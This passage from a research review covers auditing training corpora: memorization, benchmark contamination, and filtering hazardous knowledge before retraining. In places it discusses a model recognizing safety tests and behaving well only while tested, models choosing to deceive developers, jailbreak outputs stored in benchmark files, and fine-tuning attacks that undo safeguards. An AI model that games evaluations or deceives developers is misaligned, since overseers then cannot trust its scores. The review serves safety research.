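One reply is to count near-copies as copies. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call a sequence a member if the corpus contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it, for example a few changed tokens. By that definition, the training data still contained many of the completions that the model produced after exact copies were deleted. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also call some of these completions de facto members, so the disagreement is more about the definition of membership than about the facts.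 Their experiment still shows that deleting exact copies of a text does not guarantee that the model can no longer produce it.

Counting near-copies as matches doesn't solve the problem of scrambled texts, because a definition loose enough to include a version with half its tokens replaced would also include many pages that merely share a template. A defender of corpus matching can reply that scrambling takes deliberate effort and full knowledge of the target text, and that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not achieve the same effect with natural data. That reply works for an ordinary web corpus, but not where someone has a motive to hide what a model was trained on.

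Cooper and colleagues also ask for a baseline, because some text is so predictable that a good model will complete it without having seen it in training. A match is therefore evidence of memorization only if the model reproduces comparable text from outside the corpus much less often. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff.

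| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, training text | False-positive rate estimated from later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, later articles produced matches, which were false positives, about a quarter as often as training articles did. At 50 tokens, the only apparent false positive was text that was in fact in the training data. Long matches are therefore much better evidence of memorization than short ones, as long as the comparison texts are similar to the training texts and absent from the training data.

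For a single passage, the same idea gives a statistical test. The researcher scores the passage by the probability the model gives it, scores N comparison texts in the same way, and computes

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small p means that almost no text the model wasn't trained on is as easy for it to produce as the text being tested. With 5,000 comparison texts, p can't fall below 0.0002, so stronger claims require more comparison texts.

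To measure memorization of a whole book, Cooper and colleagues compared its passages with those of a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorized only if it scored higher than every passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older texts. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained on the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, and by this standard it had memorized passages covering 68.5% of the book. Passages likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts made up only 12.3% of the book, so an attacker would probably never see most of the memorized text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that failure to extract a text therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it.

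### What a match means for personal data

A match in an exact index proves that the words occur in the corpus, but it does not show why the model produced them. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 32B completed 1.6% of the Python functions in a training dataset almost word for word, but a reference model with less exposure to them did so for 1.2%. Most of those matches are therefore poor evidence that the extra training on these functions mattered.

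The 50-token threshold is far too high for personal data. A phone number is only a few tokens, but a match can be strong evidence of memorization because the digits are arbitrary. A match on an email address such as firstname.lastname@company.com is weaker evidence, because a model could guess it from the person's name and employer.

Subramani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models had memorized 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from The Pile. Given the text that precedes each one, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%. Memorization also increased over the second half of training. Exact matching suits contact details because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

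Someone who already has the text before a phone number can probably find the page and read the number there. A stranger who knows only a name is a more realistic threat. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested both cases by prompting GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model, with the 50 to 200 tokens before an email address and, separately, with requests such as "the email address of" followed by the person's name. The 13.6% figure for Pythia measures only leaks prompted by the preceding text. PropMe's low rates for ordinary sentences are mildly reassuring about accidental leaks, but Barmina and colleagues did not count personal data separately, and a model can disclose a phone number without producing a 50-token match.

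A match also doesn't show that the model has connected the detail to the right person. The output might pair Jane Doe's name with a number from the corpus that belongs to someone else, which would still be a privacy problem for that other person. Matching can also miss a disclosure. The output "Jane has a nursing job and lives on Mill Lane" discloses the same facts as the training sentence, but a search for long matches finds nothing. Matching therefore undercounts leaks of facts that are easy to paraphrase, such as a medical diagnosis, and works best for names, numbers and addresses.

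The retraining results suggest that when someone asks a developer to delete their data, removing every exact copy of a page may not be enough if other sites have republished the text with small changes. The developer would also need to find and remove near-copies, retrain the model, and test whether it still produces the person's details.

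## Searching the corpora for benchmark questions

Evaluators usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can download. If those questions leaked into the training data, the score can be misleading.

The resulting error depends on the kind of safety test. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (2024), uses harmless multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in place of dangerous ones. A model that has memorized the answers looks more dangerous than it is. A filter that removes only the pages quoting the questions can cause the opposite error, because it lowers the score but leaves the knowledge in the corpus. Other tests measure conduct, such as the refusal benchmarks described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which consist of harmful questions that a safe model should decline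 to answer. A model trained on those questions, each followed by a refusal, may pass the test and still help with a harmful request that the test doesn't include. Making a model look safer than it is in this way is a more serious error than making it look more dangerous.

### The 13-gram check

The usual check, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3, looks for 13 consecutive words that a test question shares with the training text. Take this question:

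"A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?"

A 20-word benchmark question contains eight sequences of 13 words (words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14 and so on). If the corpus contains any of the eight, a check for 13-word matches flags the question. The developer can then delete the matching document, or the evaluator can drop the question.

Suppose a web page asks, "Before noon, a baker sold 70 of the rolls on her 12 trays, which held 8 each. How many remained?" The problem and the answer are the same, but the two versions never share more than two words in a row, so the check would miss it. Replacing any one of the original's 8th to 13th words would also defeat the check, because all eight sequences contain those words. The number 70 is the 12th word, so the check would miss a page that poses the same problem with 60 in place of 70. It would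 also miss a translation.

Shorter sequences catch more copies but also flag more unrelated text. Ai2's decontamination tool looks for five matching tokens by default. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, raised this to eight. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, the match rate was 0.01% or lower, but the report notes that its search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *MidTool* (2026) used the same tool on a mid-training dataset and found fewer than 20 matches, all of them generic programming documentation. These results rule out little beyond widespread word-for-word copying.

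### What exact search found

Xu, Liu and colleagues used infini-gram mini, their compressed index, to search web corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and looked up every piece. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its pieces occurred in the corpus, and suspicious if between 20% and 80% did.

The contamination rates appear in Infini-gram mini's public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which covers The Pile, DCLM-baseline and six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2025. Anyone can submit another benchmark by uploading a file or naming a public dataset, and specifying the field to search. The table gives the share of dirty questions for eight of the benchmarks.

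| Benchmark | Content | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Lowest and highest of six 2025 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in dozens of subjects | 13.2% | 28.4% | 9.0–13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.8% | 34.1% | 3.1–11.9% |
| SQuAD | Questions about given passages | 2.8% | 40.1% | 1.5–33.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7–74.2% |
| AIME 2024 | A mathematics contest (30 problems) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3–40.0% |
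| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7–2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0–0.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for GSM8K was 0.7% in the April crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. A few pages can cause such a jump. Xu, Liu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches in the January crawl to a single dataset, hosted on Hugging Face, that reuses the questions with deliberately wrong solutions. The rate for one crawl therefore depends heavily on which pages the crawler visited. A corpus built from many crawls is more likely to include such a page, which helps explain why DCLM-baseline, drawn from about a decade of crawls, has higher rates for MMLU and ARC-Challenge than any single crawl.

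A leaked question matters more if the answer leaked too. A language model sorted the matches and classified 82.6% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline as appearing with the correct answer in the format of the test, and 10.9% as appearing with no answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. False positives made up 1% to 3% and mostly involved very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched an unrelated list of sentences.

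Many benchmark questions leak through pages other than copies of the benchmark. The AIME problems are on a mathematics website that publishes past contests, and an MMLU question about credit periods is on a quiz page. A blogger quoted a sample question from GPQA, and a research paper quoted one from OpenbookQA. Keeping crawlers away from the benchmark's own files would not have prevented any of these leaks. The SQuAD figure probably reflects Wikipedia text in the corpus rather than leaked questions, because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and the bulletin's instructions specify the passage, not the question, for tests of language understanding.

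### Two audits of DCLM

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran a 13-gram check on four corpora and found far less contamination than the bulletin did. For nine of their twelve benchmarks, under 0.3% of items had matches in every corpus they checked. In DCLM, they found matches for 0.64% of MMLU and 0.08% of ARC-Challenge, compared with the bulletin's 28.4% and 34.1%.

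Such low figures are probably due to how little text they searched rather than to their rule, which is looser in one respect because a single shared 13-gram is enough. They took at most a million documents from each corpus, and their copy of DCLM has 630 million. A sample that small has a 1.6% chance of including a question that appears in ten documents, and a 15% chance of including one that appears in a hundred.

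The two audits also searched different parts of the test items. Kim and colleagues included passages and answer options, which explains their highest rate, 11.25% for BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the matches were mostly encyclopedic passages. The model receives the passage during the test, and finding that passage in the corpus doesn't reveal the answer.

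Kim and colleagues ran the audit to check whether copied benchmark questions explained their main result. They had trained models on the fifth of DCLM whose word frequencies were closest to those of seven benchmarks. A 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored 4.13 percentage points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on a random fifth. They then deleted every document in the full corpus that shared a 13-gram with any of the twelve benchmarks (0.13% of documents), repeated the selection and trained again. The advantage was still 3.40 points, so copied questions explain little of the gain, though the check would have left paraphrases in the data. On four benchmarks that had not guided the selection, average scores were close to those from training on the random sample. Training on text that merely resembles a test can therefore raise the score on that test by several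 points without much effect on others.

Searching for similar wording finds somewhat more leaks than searching for exact matches. Yoneda and colleagues found exact matches for 338 of 2,564 test questions (13.2%). After checking the near matches by hand, they added 36 more (1.4%), including problems that differed from the original only in their numbers. Their word-by-word search would still miss the second version of the baker problem.

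### The same problem in different words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose or answer the same problem as a test question in different words. Their definition also includes texts that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea, as long as learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the test question.

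The researchers used embedding search to find the training texts closest to each question. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training mixes and all the post-training data of the instruction-following model, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The search took two days on eight processors. For two programming benchmarks, they picked 100 candidates per question from each of five datasets, drawing from the 0.1% of texts most similar to the question. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those it had flagged.

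The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the competition problems in CodeForces. The MBPP result is unsurprising, since tasks such as flattening a nested list are routine for programmers. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds. They searched only a sample of the pretraining text, and the first judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covers only part of the other. But false positives push the figures up, and one false positive is enough to count a question as contaminated. On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand as non-duplicates, the first judge was wrong up to 5.5% of the time. If the second check cut this to 1%, a question with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still have a 63% chance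 of at least one false positive. This hardly affects MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure could be too high. A more cautious estimate is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

They then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
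|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Ai2's procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Ai2 had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed the easiest duplicates to catch before the count. Even so, string matching is clearly unsuited to this kind of text.

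The search also found that one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids. Ai2 had reported that the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise largely to the leaked puzzles. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they could find it only because Ai2 publishes its data, and that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models.

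Some developers now use a language model as a judge when decontaminating their own data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on NVIDIA's newer models, describes a check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks. The check shortlists training samples that resemble a test question, and the judge then looks for copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. That match rate is far below those for MBPP and CodeForces, but the benchmarks and the definition of a duplicate differed.

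Removing everything that looks similar to a benchmark question is a poor alternative because it also discards uncontaminated data. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined decontamination of reinforcement-learning data, where many problems follow the same template with different numbers. At permissive similarity thresholds, most of the sampled removals were not contamination. At strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98, 20% and 25% of the sampled removals, respectively, were still mistakes.

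### What semantic duplicates do to a score

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues generated semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on them, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries built from logical outlines, they wrote new stories from the same or slightly altered outlines. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for the model to learn from. Each cell below gives accuracy on the half that had duplicates in the training data, followed by accuracy on the other half.

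| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact duplicates | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9%; 87.3% | 85.7–87.5%; 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4%; 43.4% | 28.0–39.2%; 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0%; 48.8% | 55.1%; 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it had learned something about this type of murder mystery rather than memorizing answers. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar to the questions but not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score. On ZebraLogic, fine-tuning on semantic duplicates helped little, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than eight points. ZebraLogic is a poor test case because the model had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

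These experiments used far more duplicates than a normal training set would contain. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than when trained on clean data, and Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points higher.

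The Olmo 3 result is the weakest. There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The rate is also natural only in a limited sense, because it comes from beginners' Python exercises, which are very common, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because they duplicated 125 questions at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Some of the gain may also come from Opus's worked solutions, which could teach a better way to solve such mysteries.

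### Is it legitimate learning?

A model that reads many Python exercises and then solves a new one has arguably not cheated, just as students who do better in an exam after practising on similar problems have not. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, that developers may aim to cover every common task in training and that a model can be useful even if it handles only tasks like those in its training data. They answer that developers should then say so, because readers take a reasoning benchmark to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

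Their case depends on the improvement being confined to the benchmark, and the evidence for that is weak. They compared MuSR with True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which the model scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard may not show a real improvement. They compared ZebraLogic with a school science test that has no logic puzzles. The closest comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of Python exercises, and the HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The experiments are good evidence that training on duplicates of some questions can raise scores on the rest of a benchmark, but they don't rule out that the model also learned something more general.

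Semantic duplicates in the training data are less of a problem for safety tests of knowledge than for tests of conduct. A web page that states a hazardous fact is a semantic duplicate of a question about that fact, even if the wording differs, but a model that learned the fact from the page does know it, so its score is no less valid. A conduct test is meant to predict how a model will behave in situations that nobody has written down. If training on one set of refusal questions improves refusals only on questions of the same style, the score on those questions overstates how safe the model will be in use.

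Keeping some test questions secret offers only limited protection against contamination. The second half of MuSR was, in effect, a secret test set, and scores on it rose because the model had trained on questions built the same way. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one. Its categories need more work, since two outside coders often disagreed when applying them to the same documents.

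### Searches for safety tests

Very little of this work covers safety tests. None of the 24 benchmarks listed in the bulletin measures hazardous knowledge or conduct, and neither do the benchmarks of Kim and colleagues or of Spiesberger and colleagues. No one appears to have published a search of an open corpus for WMDP's questions, although the bulletin would accept them. The Pile and DCLM-baseline were complete before WMDP came out in 2024, so they can't contain copies of the benchmark, though they may contain text used in writing it. Dolma 3 is more recent and could contain copies.

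An exact search would be simple and would identify the WMDP questions that a model might have memorized. A search for semantic duplicates would need more care because the resulting list of pages, like a detailed inventory of dual-use text, could help attackers.

When a safety benchmark leaks into a training corpus, examples of bad behavior can leak with it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the public files of JailbreakBench, which tests whether attackers can get a model to answer harmful requests. The files contain 1,803 plain-text responses from attacked models, including phishing instructions and defamatory articles, and 940 of the responses are marked as successful attacks. A model trained on them might learn to comply with the requests, which would lower its safety score instead of raising it. The study did not check whether any training corpus contains these files.

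Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files so that developers can find and remove every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularized the method in 2022. The post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that several models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench string. This is strong evidence that the models trained on text containing the string, but that text could be a blog post about evaluations rather than the test itself. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions, whether or not it includes a canary, and that this is the stronger method. Searching for the questions finds copies that lack the string, but it misses discussions of a test that include the string without quoting any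 questions.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same canary string in its public files and its private questions. If a model reproduces the string, possibly with small errors, its developers may have trained it on the public files. If they never had access to those files, the private questions must have leaked. It is hard to establish that they had no access when the training data is secret, because any web crawl could have picked up the public files. With an open corpus, a researcher could search for the string and read the documents that contain it.

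Published discussion of alignment tests is harder to search for because it has no fixed wording. A model that has read descriptions of a test might recognize the test and behave well only while taking it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave and found that such text contributes to misaligned behavior. Their experiment concerned writing about AI in general, so the effect of text about particular safety tests remains to be measured.

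## Removing a subject from the corpus and retraining

Retraining can show whether a model needs certain documents to learn a subject. Researchers train two models with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, one on the whole corpus and one on a copy without those documents. If only the first model can answer questions about the subject, the difference is due to either the missing documents or chance variation between training runs.

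Removing a subject from the corpus and retraining is the strongest test of where hazardous knowledge comes from, because the researchers decide which model is trained on the text. The test works whether a model learned a fact from one sentence or pieced it together from several pages.

The test requires the corpus, since someone who has only a model's weights can train it further but can't find out how it would have turned out without part of its training text. It is also expensive. In the main study of this kind, one run took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. At that price, researchers usually train only one model per condition, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

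### A keyword list, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They tested for this knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, a set of harmless proxy questions. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, half of it more web text and the rest mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions.

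The filter begins with a keyword list. To build it, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter uses simple string matching to flag any document that contains at least two of these terms. It clears more than nine documents in ten.

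A classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled texts, then screens the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones. The researchers chose to err on the side of deletion, so the classifier rejects a document if it assigns any part of the text more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword list flags, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training ones. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in mid-training, where it deletes 4.96%. A third version uses the classifier in both stages, which takes the most computation but added only 0.83% to the amount needed for training. The filtered models trained twice on some of the remaining text, so that all models trained on 550 billion tokens.

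In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents about hazardous subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. More than a third of the test documents were about hazardous subjects, a far higher share than on the web, so the proportion of correct deletions in the real corpus was probably even lower. The strong filter therefore deleted a lot of ordinary biology.

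### What the filtered models knew

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
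| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

All three filters brought the completion score down to about the level of guessing and reduced general ability only slightly. The model trained with the strong filter lost 1.7 points on MMLU. The models trained with the weaker filters had higher averages than the unfiltered model, mainly because of one reading test on which scores ranged from 47% to 54%, probably due to variation between runs. With roughly a thousand hazardous-biology questions in each set, chance can move a score by more than a point, so the results don't show which filter works best.

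O'Brien and colleagues added the completion questions because WMDP's multiple-choice format lets a model score well without the knowledge being tested. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the four options without the question. The researchers discarded the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, and the remaining 868 make up the multiple-choice column. On the full set, the strong filter lowered the score from 52.8% to 39.9%.

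In the completion format, the model never sees the four options together. The researchers compute how probable the model finds each answer a as a continuation of the question,

score(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where n is the length of the answer. Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing simply because they are long. The model is right if the correct answer has the highest score. This left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above".

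The two formats give different estimates of how much knowledge survived. The strong filter removed all of the advantage over guessing on completion questions but only about 42% of it on multiple choice. Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks that also worked on the 868 questions. Some may also come from knowledge of general biology, which would let a model rule out wrong options even if it couldn't produce the right answer. The second possibility is more worrying, but the scores don't distinguish between them.

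The researchers do rule out one simpler explanation, that the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions and left the model unused to the format. When they trained both models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, the gap stayed at about ten points, with the unfiltered model rising from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%.

### Teaching the subject back

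Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the hazardous subjects. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the comparison safeguards lasted.

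Those safeguards included circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until someone modified the model. More training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, quickly undid it but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. If the deleted documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the pretraining data, over a hundred times as much text as the attack used. The researchers expect that an attacker would mainly struggle to find good material, since WMDP's questions and papers alone cost more than $200,000 to produce. They leave open how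 much a collection of truly dangerous text would cost and how well it would work.

Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about paper abstracts, then gave models the questions with and without the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even with it, but no defence held against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

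A search engine could put the same text into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with that search engine could find the papers without the model. But a novice may also need help understanding the papers, and a filtered model can apparently still give some help.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect details, then mixed these false versions into the mid-training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the hazardous-biology scores, perhaps because the fake papers made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of the test questions.

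### What a removal proves

These results show that, at this size and with this much training, the models needed something in the deleted documents to answer the completion questions. DCLM's 500 billion tokens made up 410 million documents, so the strong filter removed about 35 million of them, and the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

Testing the documents one at a time wouldn't settle it either. Suppose two pages state the same fact and either is enough to teach it. Deleting one page changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant, but deleting both prevents the model from learning the fact. In the notation of the first section, Δ({a}) = Δ({b}) = 0 while Δ({a, b}) is large. There may therefore be no fair way to divide a set's effect among its documents.

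The filter that used the classifier in both stages restored many flagged documents, but models trained on its output scored about the same as those trained on the strong filter's output. So the restored documents probably taught the models little about the hazardous subjects.

The experiment also does not show that a larger model would still lack the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size, and stopped once the unfiltered model could answer half of WMDP's biology questions. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with far more training scores 43% on the completion questions, against 36% for their unfiltered model. A filtered model trained for that long might learn more from the 2% of relevant documents that the keyword list misses, or infer some answers from general biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether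 larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly approved.

The best evidence on size comes from filtering out medicine, a harmless subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed it from FineWeb-Edu while trying to preserve biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect as an equivalent loss of training computation. A 30-fold slowdown means that a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation.

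For the largest models, deleting whole documents caused a roughly 30-fold slowdown, while replacing only the medical tokens with a placeholder caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The token filter catches medical sentences in documents that are mostly about something else, and it loses less neighbouring biology for the same effect on medicine. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so the effect wasn't limited to predicting text.

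This result is encouraging, but it covers only small models and a very common subject. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that filtering misses, or from examples that a search tool adds to its prompt.

### A filter on a secret corpus

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without documents that a classifier flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so both models had the same number of training examples.

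Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognizing the documents to remove, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet did best on labelled test documents but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, that did nearly as well. When Sonnet rechecked the documents this model flagged, filtering slightly raised the retrained model's score on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages. A classifier's accuracy on such a test is evidently a poor predictor of how filtering with it will affect a model.

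With Anthropic's chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant drop. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the advantage on the full set of WMDP biology questions, but the two studies covered different subjects, and neither figure excludes questions that a model can answer using shortcuts. Anthropic's figure may also overstate the filter's effect, because it comes from one of several filter settings that the researchers compared.

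Anthropic did not disclose the corpus or the size of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment or read what the filter deleted. Other developers give even less detail. O'Brien and colleagues found several who mentioned filtering hazardous text, but none who explained precisely what they removed and how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

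### Removing bad behaviour

Deletion has worked less well for changing how a model behaves than for changing what it knows. *Safety Pretraining* compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of safe and harmful web text. All of them learned to refuse harmful requests in post-training and were then trained on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

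| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the documents rated safest | 43.8% |
| The same, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe. The paper's explanation is that a model never exposed to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, on top of the other measures, reduced the rate to about 8%. Because the measures were added in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how well each would work alone.

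O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile this with their own success. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so deleting that part can leave a model ignorant of them. Rudeness and willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts, and a model can learn them from almost any part of the corpus. To test this hypothesis, they attacked two models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. These results fit the hypothesis, but the models were very small.

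Tice and colleagues tested whether what a corpus says about AI affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens or slightly more. The baseline started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. For the filtered model, they deleted both general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two models on the full corpus plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behave either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

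The models then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503.

| Corpus | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
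| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

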